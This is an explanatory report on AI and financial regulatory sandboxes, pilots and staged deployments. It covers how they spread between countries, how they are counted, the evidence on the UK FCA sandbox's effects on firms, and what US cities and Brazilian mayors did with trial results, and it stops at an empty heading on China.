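# Whether AI safety pilots, sandboxes and staged deployments spread or remain isolated

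## What are AI pilots, sandboxes and staged deployments, and what does it mean for one to spread?

Pilots, regulatory sandboxes and staged deployments are ways of trying something on a small scale before committing to it. In artificial intelligence (AI), a regulator may let a few firms test a diagnostic tool under supervision, or a developer may release a new system to a few hundred users before opening it to everyone. Some of these trials lead to laws or are copied abroad, while others stop when money or interest runs out. Whether a trial spread and whether it worked are separate questions, and people can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

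### What is on trial, and who decides

A *pilot* is a time-limited trial of a rule, procedure or system, run to decide whether to continue or extend it. In Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025, a government agency and a non-profit foundation paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The 17 came from nine countries, according to the OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*. One chatbot handled English queries safely but leaked confidential information when a tester wrote to it in Mandarin. That finding was useful to the chatbot's owner, but the pilot was mainly a trial of the procedure, to find out whether outside technical testing of this sort is practical.

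A *regulatory sandbox* lets selected firms test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relief from certain rules. Britain's financial regulator opened the first formal one in 2015, and other fields took up the idea. Norway's data protection authority runs one for AI. One participant, Finterai, wanted to help banks detect money laundering with machine learning, but privacy rules stop banks from pooling their customers' transactions. In the sandbox, the company explored federated learning, in which the banks train a model together while each keeps its own data. The Datasphere Initiative, a think tank that keeps a worldwide list of sandboxes, describes the case in *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026).

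A *staged deployment* is the release of a system to successively larger groups, places or uses, with a decision before each step. Of the 17 applications in the Singapore pilot, nine were fully live, one was still in testing, and seven were in beta or open only to a limited group of users. Those seven are staged deployments if someone reviews how the limited release went before widening it. A product that is labelled "beta" for years while anyone can sign up is not a staged deployment.

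The trials differ in what they can change and in who decides whether to continue. A pilot can change a procedure or a rule, and the body that ran or funded it normally decides whether to carry on. A staged deployment changes how many people are exposed to a fault. If a fault appears while the system has 500 users, it affects at most 500 people rather than five million. The developer usually decides alone whether to widen the release, unless the law requires a permit.

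In a sandbox, the firm can redesign its product and choose whether to launch it, while the regulator can issue guidance or, where the law allows, waive a requirement. Changing the law is usually up to a legislature that took no part in the trial, so a regulator may learn that a rule is badly drafted but have no power to redraft it. The OECD notes that even Korea, which has long experience of regulatory experiments, finds it hard to turn sandbox results into better regulation.

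### Copying, expansion, permanent adoption and lapse

"Spread" covers several outcomes. *Copying* means that another organisation or jurisdiction starts its own version of a trial. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, finished a sandbox pilot in September 2020. By February 2021, its Norwegian and French counterparts had both launched sandboxes based on the British framework, according to a law firm note, Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Regulatory Sandboxes are Gaining Traction with European Data Protection Authorities* (2021).

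*Expansion* means the same programme takes in more participants, sectors or places. The Singapore programme had tested 30 applications by May 2026, up from 17 in its pilot phase.

*Permanent adoption* means that a trial's procedure or finding becomes part of standing law, guidance, budgets or routine practice. Singapore adopted a procedure when it turned its pilot into an ongoing sandbox in July 2025. Spain adopted findings in December 2025, when its AI supervision agency published guidance on the EU's AI Act that drew on the country's sandbox pilot.

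A trial *lapses* when it ends and nobody continues its procedure or uses what it found.

An invented case shows how these outcomes can occur separately. Suppose the housing regulator of a small country lets six firms test chatbots that advise tenants facing eviction. For twelve months it suspends the rule that only licensed advisers may give such advice. The trial produces one solid finding. The chatbots explain the law well but often get the appeal deadline wrong, and a human check on the dates catches nearly all of these errors.

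Now suppose that delegations visit, and nine other countries open tenant-advice sandboxes with the same application form and twelve-month term, but none requires a check on dates. At home, the regulator files the results away, the licensing rule comes back into force and the six firms withdraw. The sandbox format has spread, but neither the nine countries nor the home regulator has acted on the finding.

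Or suppose nobody visits. Parliament writes the date check into the licensing law and allows any chatbot that has it, and the regulator closes the sandbox because it has no rule left to suspend. The number of sandboxes would rise by nine with the copying and fall by one with the new law. To learn whether the chatbots kept more tenants in their homes, someone would have to compare tenants who used them with tenants who did not, and either case could happen without that comparison.

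Real financial sandboxes seem more like the story with the delegations. *Do Regulatory Sandboxes Impact Financial Inclusion?*, by CGAP, a research group on access to finance, found little evidence that sandboxes had produced formal changes in regulation, although regulators' survey answers had suggested otherwise. CGAP allows that the effect may be informal, such as a regulator reading an old rule differently, or may take longer to appear.

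### Why one government follows another

*Policy diffusion* occurs when one government's policy choice affects the choices of others. Similar policies alone don't prove it. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016), in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, compare governments that respond separately to the same pressure with people who open umbrellas when it starts to rain. If a dozen countries open AI sandboxes in the same year, they may be influencing each other, or each may be responding separately to ChatGPT.

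Where there is influence, it can work in four ways. A government may learn, adopting a policy because it did well elsewhere. It may compete, for fear of losing firms or money to a neighbour. It may imitate a government it admires, regardless of the policy's results there. Or it may be coerced, when a more powerful body pressures it or places it under a legal duty. Maggetti and Gilardi leave coercion out because for them diffusion implies that no central actor coordinates the spread. Coercion has to be included for AI sandboxes, because EU law requires every member state to set up or join at least one. The deadline was 2 August 2026 when the European Parliamentary Research Service published *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026).

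Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, managed to tell the four apart in a single body of data. They followed smoking restrictions in the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000 and gave each mechanism its own measure:

- For learning, they took the share of a state's population living in other cities that already had the restriction. A 10% rise in that share went with 49% higher odds that a city would adopt it too.
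- For competition, they compared the population of nearby cities without the restriction with the city's own, since smokers could go and eat there instead. A city with three unrestricted neighbours of its own size had 14% lower odds of acting than a city with no neighbours.
- For imitation, they checked whether the nearest bigger city had acted. If it had, the smaller city was three times as likely to follow in any given year.
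- For coercion, they looked at state law. Where a state barred local restrictions, the odds of a city passing one fell by 94%.

Each of these figures comes from a model that includes only one mechanism, so it may partly reflect the effects of the others. Shipan and Volden also found that the effect of imitation faded sooner than the other effects and that larger cities relied on imitation less.

The measure of learning is the weakest. It is the share of people already living under a law, which Shipan and Volden themselves describe as a city's opportunity to learn. They defend it by arguing that governments rarely repealed these laws and that health research had shown the laws worked. AI sandboxes have no comparable evidence behind them, so we can infer very little about learning from a long list of adopters. This problem is common in diffusion research. Maggetti and Gilardi reviewed 114 studies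 and found 47 uses of an indicator for learning. Only 18 of these measured whether the policy had succeeded.

For AI sandboxes, the traces to look for would be roughly these:

| Mechanism | Trace in the record |
|---|---|
| Learning | Adopters wait for published results, cite them, and drop features that failed elsewhere. Poor results slow adoption down. |
| Competition | Adoption clusters among places that court the same firms. Bills and speeches dwell on investment, and entry terms loosen. |
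| Imitation | Adopters take the name and format of a prestigious scheme, often before it has results, and may make little use of it afterwards. |
| Pressure or legal duty | A statute, treaty or funding condition comes first, and adoptions bunch around its deadline. |

Most real cases will fit more than one of these explanations. The Norwegian and French data protection sandboxes opened within months of the end of the British pilot. That timing fits learning, but it would also fit if the two authorities had only admired their British colleagues. Knowing whether they read the pilot's results and changed anything because of them would settle the question.

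### How many AI sandboxes are there?

The Datasphere Initiative had mapped 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries by 2 July 2026, the latest worldwide count. The United States has 17 and the United Kingdom 11. The initiative defines a sandbox broadly, as "a controlled learning environment" for testing AI systems, uses of AI or ways of governing it, under set conditions, time limits and safeguards. A scheme can qualify even if it tests AI alongside other technologies or isn't called a sandbox. The oldest entry is precisionFDA, a cloud computing platform that the US Food and Drug Administration launched in 2015.

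Only 49 of the 90 are regulatory in purpose. Another 23 are "operational", meaning they offer data, software or computing power for testing, and 18 are a mixture. So at most 67 could be regulatory sandboxes in the sense defined above. The press release for the same study, the Datasphere Initiative's *Bridging governance and growth* (2026), gives a different breakdown of 46, 15 and 13, which adds up to 74 rather than 90.

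IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, publishes a much smaller list, *Global AI Sandboxes* (2025). It had ten entries in October 2025, counting the whole EU as one. Two were bills that had not passed, three had legal authority but were not yet running as sandboxes, one was in planning and one had paused. IAPP classed the other three, in Utah, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, as running, which means they had admitted participants and were collecting data.

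The gap between 90 and three comes mostly from differing definitions, and the OECD says that no definition of a regulatory sandbox is universally accepted. The term is used loosely in finance too. *Choosing Not to Experiment* (2026) had to separate supervised live testing from advisory programmes, statutory exemptions and innovation hubs before it could compare 30 European jurisdictions. Eleven of the 30 operate a financial sandbox. Many of the others already had a different tool for helping new firms, so the lack of a sandbox does not necessarily mean that a regulator is behind.

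Markellos, Ennis and colleagues (2024) analysed 199 sandboxes in 92 countries, and the Datasphere Initiative's full list now has 263 in 93 countries. Both figures cover every sector, from energy to telecommunications, so neither is a count of AI sandboxes alone.

Growth over time is even harder to measure. The Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes for AI* (2025) counted 31 national AI sandboxes in January 2025, and the newer study counted 90 sandboxes eighteen months later. But the newer study's launch dates show that 69 of those 90 had opened before 2025. Most of the increase must therefore come from a wider search and broader criteria, which include local and multi-country schemes that the earlier count left out.

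Counts of sandboxes hardly reflect closures. The yearly launches in the 2026 study add up to its total of 90, so the total includes everything that opened, even if it has since closed. IAPP listed Zurich's AI sandbox as paused after its 2022–24 run, but nine months later the Datasphere Initiative described it in the present tense. It may have reopened in between, but a count of launches would be the same either way. Nobody seems to have measured how often sandboxes close without notice. Agencies have obvious reasons to publicise an opening and few to publicise a closure. Researchers have also tended to focus on adoption, which Gilardi (2016) calls a natural focus for diffusion research, while noting that abandonment can be studied too.

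Some schemes also have no participants. Wyoming's two financial sandboxes began taking applications in January 2020 and had no participants by November 2021, according to RealClearPolicy's *State Lawmakers Need to Make Regulatory Sandboxes a Success* (2022), which found the same in Kentucky, Nevada and Utah. Nevada's programme, REPPI (2023), reported that participation there and in most other states with sandboxes was still "non-existent or very limited". AI policy in general has a similar gap between adoption and implementation. An index of 135 countries found evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a framework for responsible AI was in force, as reported in Zawya's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*.

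The count of 90 is already out of date. On 28 October 2026 Dubai launched an AI sandbox for companies whose products are ready for real-world testing, according to WAM's *Dubai Future Foundation launches AI Sandbox* (2026). Applications are open until 18 December, so no trials have started yet.

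## How did financial sandboxes reach dozens of countries, and did they work?

The regulatory sandbox began in finance, where researchers have had the longest to study it. More than 50 countries copied the British original within about five years. The first independent study of firms in the British sandbox appeared only in November 2020 and found that taking part helped them raise money. A second study, in 2022, found no such gain. Neither study measured whether customers were better off or whether regulation improved.

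### The British plan

In 2015 the UK Treasury asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, whether a sandbox was feasible. The answer came that November in the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015). The FCA proposed a "safe space" in which financial technology (fintech) firms could try products on real customers before they met every requirement for a full launch. It planned to use four tools:

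- A restricted authorisation is a licence that covers the test and nothing more. Its requirements are lighter than those of a full licence.
- Individual guidance tells a firm how the FCA reads the rules for its product. A firm that follows the guidance knows the FCA will not act against it.
- A waiver relaxes a particular FCA rule for the length of the test.
- A no-enforcement letter promises that the FCA won't take action over the test if the firm keeps to the agreed terms. Customers can still sue.

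None of these tools could override EU law, which then governed much of British finance.

The FCA also considered several ways to protect customers. Firms could ask for informed consent, as in clinical trials, or promise to compensate customers for all losses. The FCA preferred to choose safeguards case by case.

The stated aim was competition that would benefit consumers, but the FCA also wanted Britain to stay Europe's leading fintech centre. It expected the sandbox to help firms reach the market faster and raise money more easily. There were no earlier sandboxes to draw evidence from, so it borrowed figures from medicine. These suggested that regulatory uncertainty could lengthen the time to market for medical devices by about a third and cut drug companies' valuations by about 15%. The FCA said it would spend the first year piloting the sandbox with a limited number of firms.

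### One cohort, from application to exit

The FCA took its first applications in mid-2016, which is why some writers date the sandbox to 2015 and others to 2016. Sixty-nine firms applied and the FCA accepted 24, according to figures the FCA (2026) released after a freedom of information request. Applicants had to offer something new that could benefit UK consumers, and to show that they needed the sandbox and were ready to test.

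According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), each firm got a case officer, who helped it design the test and work out which rules applied. Nearly all the start-ups needed a restricted authorisation, which became the tool the FCA used most. Every firm also had to write an exit plan so that it could close the test at any point without leaving customers stranded.

Other safeguards depended on the product. One firm in the early cohorts offered automated financial advice. Its customers received their report at once, with an instruction not to act on it until a second message confirmed that a human adviser had checked it. Another firm promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of its value interest-free. The FCA made that firm hold extra capital in case the houses didn't sell.

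Tests lasted up to six months, and three-quarters of the first cohort, or about 18 firms, completed theirs. Across the first two cohorts, nine of the 50 firms that the FCA counted as accepted never managed to test, some because they could not sign up a partner they needed. Some banks also refused accounts to sandbox firms, especially those that dealt in digital currencies. One firm that did test sent pounds to South Africa through a digital currency. Every transfer arrived within an hour, at rates between 5% and 50% better than the best alternative.

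At the end of its test, each firm sent the FCA a final report and decided whether to launch. About 90% of the firms that had finished were heading for a wider launch, and at least 40% had received investment during or after their test. Around a third had substantially changed their business model because of what they learned.

The FCA listed these figures as indicators of success, but they have no comparison group. The FCA had picked the firms for their promise, and some would have found investors anyway. As indicators of consumer protection, the FCA cited that every test had followed the standard safeguards and that it had designed extra ones. It did not report how many customers complained or lost money.

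Britain still runs its sandbox, and since 2021 has taken applications on a rolling basis instead of in cohorts. Applications rose from 52 in the year to March 2025 to 142 in the following year. The FCA accepted 14 of the 142, although some decisions may still have been pending when it compiled the figures. The programme has lasted without growing very large, with roughly 200 applications accepted in ten years.

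### Did other countries wait for the results?

Financial sandboxes began to spread before the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had published a review of its own. Financial regulators announced four first-time sandboxes in 2016, 13 in 2017 and 23 in 2018. The FCA published its first-year review in October 2017, too late to inform the 2016 schemes and probably most of the 2017 ones. *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes* (Nabil, 2024) lists Australia, Hong Kong, Singapore, Switzerland and South Korea among the early followers, and cites a World Bank count of 73 sandboxes, existing or announced, in 57 jurisdictions by November 2020.

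In November 2020, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues published *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, which presented what they believed was the first firm-level evidence on whether a sandbox worked. By then, most of the governments that copied the idea had already done so, without an independent measurement of results.

Regulators that copied the scheme may still have learned how to run a sandbox. One that copied it in 2018 could read in the FCA's review that firms wanted to take part and that the tests had followed the safeguards. It could also save a lot of work by borrowing the entry criteria and the legal tools. But it could do all this without knowing whether a sandbox was worth running.

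The other explanation is that countries adopted sandboxes to send a signal. *Choosing Not to Experiment* notes that people widely take a sandbox as a sign that a regulator is modern and friendly to innovation. *Open for Business* traces the idea's spread using media articles, policy documents and political speeches, and sets out the arguments made for it in three countries. The American law professor Hilary Allen, in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), points out that such a signal loses value as more countries send it. A government with that motive therefore has reason to hurry rather than wait several years for data.

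Signalling alone can't explain the spread of sandboxes, because it would have led nearly every European regulator to open one, and most have not. No single condition comes close to explaining which ones did. Domestic politics also matters. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a sandbox in September 2019 and let it expire three years later. Nabil attributes this to the agency's lack of interest under the Biden administration.

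### Did the firms gain?

Cornelli and colleagues, most of them economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, studied the first five British cohorts. The FCA had accepted 118 firms by April 2019. The researchers excluded large and listed companies and firms with incomplete records, which left 56. They tracked how much capital each firm raised every quarter from the start of 2014 to mid-2019.

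To estimate what those firms would have raised without the sandbox, the economists used two comparison groups. The first was sandbox firms from later cohorts, before they entered. Because these firms would also pass the FCA's selection, a gap between them and the firms already in the sandbox could not simply mean that the FCA picks good firms. The second group was 158 firms drawn from a random sample of about 1,400 fintech firms that never entered, chosen to match 54 of the sandbox firms on age, industry, location, business status and the chief executive's gender.

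In both comparisons, firms raised about 15% more capital in the two years after entering the sandbox. That is roughly $700,000, based on the average deal of $4.7 million. A few very large deals pull that average up, so a typical firm probably gained less.

Entering the sandbox increased a firm's chance of raising any capital by about 50%, a figure that still appears in publicity for the sandbox, such as The Global City's *When regulation enables innovation*. The figure is easy to misread because it is relative to a low base. Only about 6% of firms raised money in an average quarter, and entry increased that by 3 percentage points, to about 9%.

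The published version of the study, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also reports that sandbox firms were significantly more likely than comparable firms to still be in business, and that they patented substantially more.

Cornelli and colleagues found no sign that firms were already pulling ahead before they entered the sandbox, and the gain appeared in the first quarter afterwards, which makes selection a less likely explanation. But a firm must have a product ready to test before it can enter, and that is also a natural time to look for investors, so some of the rise might have come then even without the sandbox.

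If the sandbox works as a *stamp of approval*, it does cause the gain, but because investors trust the FCA's choice, whatever happens in the test. Cornelli and colleagues think this is part of what happened. The effect was larger for small and young firms, which outsiders find hard to judge, and more of the money came from foreign and first-time investors. They also found that firms gained less if the chief executive had a background in financial law. This suggests that the case officers' advice helped too, since such a chief executive needs it least.

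For anyone copying the scheme, it matters whether firms benefit more from the regulator's advice or from its stamp of approval. Good advice can help firms wherever a regulator has the staff to give it. A stamp of approval is only as valuable as investors' trust in the regulator, and it sets the chosen firms apart from the rest. Knight and Mitchell warn in *The Sandbox Paradox* that sandboxes may be unfair to competitors left outside.

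A second study of the same five cohorts, *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022), found that firms were not significantly larger after entering the sandbox than before, nor more likely to raise capital. It matched each sandbox firm to one fast-growing start-up of the same age and industry. The result was much the same when it compared early entrants with later ones, as Cornelli and colleagues had done. The sandbox firms were stronger than their matches, with about 22 employees on average against 11, and they raised capital in 17% of quarters against 13%. This suggests that the sandbox mostly identified better firms.

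The two teams used different data and different statistical models. Cornelli and colleagues let the effect of entry vary with a firm's age, location and chief executive, while Hellmann and colleagues held such traits constant. Hellmann and colleagues think this may explain part of the disagreement. Their main fundraising comparison also included only 38 sandbox firms, so it could have missed a modest gain. The 15% figure is one credible estimate, but another careful study of the same scheme did not find that gain.

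Hellmann and colleagues found benefits for outsiders, the opposite of what Knight and Mitchell feared. Two to three quarters after a firm entered the sandbox, founders started more fast-growing companies in the same industry, and after a year more of the existing ones raised money. Newcomers may have copied solutions that the FCA had already accepted, or the industry may have been booming already and attracted both sandbox applicants and founders. The study controls for lasting differences between industries and for nationwide trends, but not for a boom in a single industry.

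Allen cites one more favourable study, by Jayoung James Goo and Joo-Yeun Heo, who compared nine countries in 2020 and found that venture investment in fintech rose with the introduction of a sandbox. This is weaker evidence than the British studies, because governments that open sandboxes often try to attract fintech firms in other ways too, and with nine countries it is very hard to separate the sandbox's effect from that of the other policies.

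### Customers, rules and costs

All of these studies measure what happened to companies. None measures whether customers paid less, bought unsuitable products or lost money, or whether regulators wrote better rules. Separate research by CGAP found little sign that sandboxes had formally changed any rules. Cornelli and colleagues say it was too early to judge the effects on consumers or financial stability. In the published version, as Allen notes, they add that their results do not show that sandboxes are good for society overall, partly because running one often takes public money.

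Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed for a 2019 report on the first wave of sandboxes had significantly underestimated the money and staff time needed. The office of the UN Secretary-General's Special Advocate for Inclusive Finance and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance produced the report. Staff do much of the work by hand, because each firm needs its own test design and someone who knows the rules well enough to advise it.

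The UN and Cambridge team also concluded that regulators could answer most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without a live test. An *innovation office*, which answers firms' questions about the rules without running trials, might achieve similar results for less money. The team called sandboxes "neither necessary nor sufficient" for financial inclusion (access to banking and credit for people who lack it). This warning came too late for many regulators, because about 40 sandboxes had already been announced by the end of 2018.

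A live test can still show whether people want a product and whether the technology works with real payments. The FCA also saw first-hand how banks were refusing accounts to whole categories of firm. But if a start-up mainly wants to know whether it needs a licence, a meeting may be enough.

The law professor Doug Sarro studied how Canada's provincial securities regulators handled cryptocurrency trading platforms. Firms are supposed to comply with the full rules once they leave a sandbox, but as Allen describes the study, the regulators kept using sandbox tools to oversee platforms long after the platforms had nominally left. The temporary arrangement became in effect permanent, apparently without anyone weighing the results and deciding to keep it.

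Sarro was also unimpressed by the special protections. The regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from ordinary securities, or after the harm to consumers had become serious enough to embarrass them. One case can't show how common this is elsewhere, but it undercuts the assumption that supervised testing lets a regulator spot new dangers early. It also suggests that researchers should follow firms for some years after they leave the sandbox.

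### Should AI regulators copy the model?

The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* reports that supporters of AI sandboxes often cite the British fundraising results. Allen thinks the record in finance is evidence against AI sandboxes. She doubts that relaxing the rules for selected firms benefits the public, and doubts even more that regulators learn what they need to know.

Part of her argument is that voluntary entry limits which firms a sandbox attracts. Firms have no reason to apply if they built their products to fit the existing rules or claim that the rules don't cover them. A regulator that opened a sandbox for AI hiring tools, for example, might learn a lot about vendors who wanted official guidance and very little about those who denied that employment law applied to them. Regulators then narrow the group further by choosing among the applicants, often without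 clear criteria.

Allen also worries about *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to put the industry's interests ahead of the public's. This can happen without corruption. A case officer who spends months with one company hears its views every week and, if the technology is complicated, may not know enough to question them. The agency also has a stake in the success of a company it chose. Allen expects such an agency to hesitate to tell other regulators what went wrong. She recalls that before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies failed to discuss risks that cut across their fields. AI products also cross borders and sectors, and the one attempt at joint cross-border testing in finance ended with two firms in live tests.

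Research on other experimental laws gives these worries some support. Responsible AI UK, in a response to a British government consultation, cites work by Sofia Ranchordás that criticises such experiments for loose methods, early termination and poor evaluation. But Allen's argument about capture relies mostly on incentives. Apart from Sarro's study, she offers little direct evidence that sandbox regulators became softer on firms or hid what they had learned, and the FCA did publish a review of its first year.

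Wolf-Georg Ringe, a law professor in Hamburg, has made the opposing case, which Allen quotes at length. He and Christopher Ruof had already argued for a "guided sandbox" for European fintech in *Regulating Fintech in the EU* (2020). For AI, Ringe stresses that regulators can adjust a sandbox much more quickly than lawmakers can revise legislation like the EU's AI Act, which is very hard to change. The European Commission proposed that act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Ringe adds that a controlled test can uncover risks to consumers, and that collaboration between regulators and companies can improve regulation and build trust in the technology.

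Most of Allen's objections don't undermine Ringe's point about speed, since legislation is slow whether or not the firms in a sandbox are representative. But his point depends on somebody using what the tests reveal, and this is where financial sandboxes have the weakest record. Both describe a close relationship between regulator and company, which Ringe expects to produce better rules and Allen expects to produce lenient ones.

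Nabil concedes that American sandboxes have struggled to attract applicants and to turn findings into reform, and that having many sandboxes doesn't prove they work. He still thinks AI changes too fast for regulators to write good rules without watching companies at work. He wants sandboxes to be better designed, and would prefer a few well-targeted national schemes to many small ones. Allen accepts that design can reduce some of the risks, but she wants governments to ask first whether they need a sandbox at all.

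Allen's sharpest complaint is that sandboxes roll back legal protection, but how fair this is depends on which rules a sandbox relaxes. It accurately describes a scheme that waives consumer law. It fits the British scheme less well, because that scheme relied mainly on a limited licence whose conditions firms had to meet. In the EU's AI sandboxes, companies that follow the regulator's guidance in good faith escape administrative fines but remain liable for damage to third parties, according to The Regulatory Review. However, the less a sandbox waives, the more it resembles an advice service, and the UN and Cambridge team found that advice services cost less than sandboxes.

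Dardykina (2025), in *Is There Enough Sand in the Sandbox?*, complains that the EU set out to use the sandbox model for AI without seriously trying to evaluate how well it works. A regulator with more suitable applicants than it can supervise could get better evidence by choosing among them by lot and following both groups, including their customers, for several years. A lottery would remove the selection problem that divides the two British studies. It would also make admission a weaker sign of approval, because investors would know that luck had decided who got in.

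## Are tested policies adopted because they worked, and do the results hold at scale?

Since 2015, dozens of US cities have tested changes to their letters and emails by sending one version to a random share of residents and another version, or nothing, to the rest. Each test was a *randomised controlled trial*, so the cities had unusually good evidence of what worked. If good results lead governments to adopt a policy, we would likely see it in these cities.

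### What US cities did with their results

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials that 30 cities ran between 2015 and 2019. The cities worked with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural science to public services. Each trial tested a *nudge*, a small change in wording or presentation meant to alter what people do, such as a simpler letter about an unpaid traffic fine. On average the nudges raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 15%.

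In March 2021 the researchers began asking every department what it now sent out, which took a year and about four exchanges per department. They counted a nudge as adopted if the city had used it after the trial, even if it had since stopped. By this fairly generous definition, cities adopted nudges from 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%.

The strength of the result made surprisingly little difference:

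| Trials compared | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| Effect zero or negative / positive but not statistically significant / positive and significant | 25% / 25% / 30% |
| Smallest third of effects / largest third | 17% / 38% |
| Smaller cities / larger cities | 22% / 32% |
| Original staff had left / at least one remained | 19% / 33% |
| New letter or email / change to one the city already sent | 12% (6 of 52) / 67% (14 of 21) |

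Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant. Two new mailings had raised the response by more than 20 points, yet the cities did not adopt them. Before publishing, the researchers asked 118 people, mostly academics, to predict the results. These forecasters expected a gap of 11 points between the adoption rates of new and existing communications, but the actual gap was 55 points.

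DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia. To keep using a new letter, someone has to decide to send it, find staff and make it a regular task. If the city already sends a letter every year, it only has to change the wording. Printing costs don't explain the gap, which was just as large for emails. Nor does the gap arise because well-run cities had more letters to begin with, since it persists between trials in the same city. When a new communication lapsed, the city had stopped sending anything rather than switching to other wording.

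Results did seem to matter when a trial altered an existing communication. Cities adopted a nudge after 9 of the 10 such trials that found a significant effect (90%) and 5 of the 11 that did not (45%). With so few trials, luck may account for part of the difference. In six trials the city tested several nudges and adopted one, and in five of those it chose the most effective.

The researchers could not assign existing letters at random, and departments that already write to residents may differ from others in unmeasured ways. The conditions for adoption were unusually good. The nudges cost little, each city had evidence from its own residents, and lawyers and communications staff had approved the wording before the trial. Yet the cities gained only about a third of the improvement possible from adopting every nudge with a positive effect.

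The researchers also asked city officials what would help them adopt a successful nudge. The officials said it would help most if decision-makers made adoption a priority, and they ranked stronger evidence and reminders last. One official said that evaluation was an addition to people's regular jobs, so it became a lower priority unless a manager expected it.

Some departments borrowed more loosely from what they had tested. One dropped its text reminders for court hearings but began sending similar texts about citations. Such reuse was more closely related to the size of the effect than direct adoption was, and it did not depend on an existing letter. The researchers treat this as exploratory because they heard of these cases only when city staff happened to mention them.

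### Why Brazilian mayors responded

In late 2016, the mayors of 1,818 Brazilian municipalities went to a convention in Brasília. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local presenter went through the results of several trials, and those who attended took home a short printed brief.

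About 38% of the invited mayors came. Interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited. In the control group, 31.7% used some form of tax reminder. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 21 points.

This result doesn't contradict the American one, because the two teams compared different things. Hjort and colleagues varied whether a mayor heard about the research at all, and they presented only one policy, which worked. In the United States, every city had received the results of its own trial, and several staff could still recall them years later, correctly in 14 of 15 cases. DellaVigna and colleagues compared strong results with weak ones among these already informed governments. Learning about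 an effective policy can persuade some governments to act, even if the size of the effect hardly predicts which informed governments will.

The numbers are also compatible. If the mayors who attended would otherwise have behaved like the control group, then out of every hundred, about 32 would have used reminders anyway and 10 adopted them because of the session. That leaves 58 who still had none, so most of the mayors without reminders did not introduce them after hearing the evidence.

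Existing routines may have mattered in Brazil as well. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the data and estimated that, among municipalities that already sent a letter, the session persuaded about 42% to add the recommended features to it, roughly ten times the rate for other changes. The estimate is imprecise, and they say a different model also fits the data well. They also cite work by Michael Kremer and others on projects funded by the US aid agency. Projects that used an existing distribution network were three times as likely to reach wide use as projects that had to build one, although they may also have been cheaper.

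Another likely reason is that the session reached mayors, who in Brazil have wide personal authority over municipal policy and could make reminder letters a priority. Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that a recommendation with no research behind it would have worked as well. They also chose a cheap, uncontroversial policy, and warn that mayors might respond less to a costly one.

Governments can also favour policies that don't work. *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (Sasaki, Ishihara and Kurokawa, 2025) reports a trial in Japan that tested ways to get 808 people to walk more. Financial rewards added about 1,000 steps a day, while charitable incentives had no measurable effect. The researchers also surveyed 2,400 local officials and company employees, who greatly overestimated the effect of charitable incentives. These respondents cared about outcomes other than steps too, so a scheme that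 didn't increase walking could still appeal to them.

In a separate experiment with 764 Brazilian officials, most of them mayors, Hjort and colleagues tested which research the officials trusted. The officials gave more weight to larger studies, but the extra weight was much smaller than statistical theory would justify. One Colombian study of early childhood programmes had about eleven times as many participants as a Jamaican one, but the officials gave it less than twice the weight, by the researchers' measure. They gave studies from developing countries no more weight than American ones. They were judging *external validity*, the degree to which a result found in one setting holds in another or at larger scale, and it isn't obvious that they judged it well.

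### Published effects and real ones

Many people expect a policy to lose some of its effect when it moves from a small trial to a government programme. Nudges seem to lose most of theirs. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared nudge trials in academic journals with all 126 trials run by two of the largest US nudge units, which covered 23 million people. The average nudge raised the share of people who acted by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by an estimated 1.4 points in the government trials.

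The measured effect is five-sixths smaller when a government takes over, but DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of that gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Journals prefer statistically significant results, and in a small trial only a large estimate can be significant, so published small trials tend to overstate the effect.

Suppose a nudge truly raises the response by 2 points, and many teams test it in trials so small that the standard error is 4 points. An estimate must then be nearly 8 points to be statistically significant. If journals accept only significant results, every published success will be at least roughly four times the true effect, even though each team reported its trial honestly. If a government later measures an effect of about 2 points, the gap comes from the inflated published estimates rather than from any loss of effectiveness.

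Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in the nudges, such as their subject and the behavioural technique they used. These differences matter in practice because a government unit may not be able to use the techniques that academics test. But because the comparison is between different nudges, it doesn't measure how much of a nudge's effect is lost at a larger scale. That would require running the same nudge at both scales.

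The two explanations also call for different remedies. If selective publication is to blame, a government should discount the published figure before it decides, and ask to see the trials that found nothing. If the effect really falls, the government should examine how its staff deliver the policy and to whom. The nudge units could provide an average free of selective publication because they handed over all their trials, including the failures. Judging AI sandboxes by the success stories that agencies publish introduces the same bias as reading only the trials published in journals.

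### China's trials in favourable places

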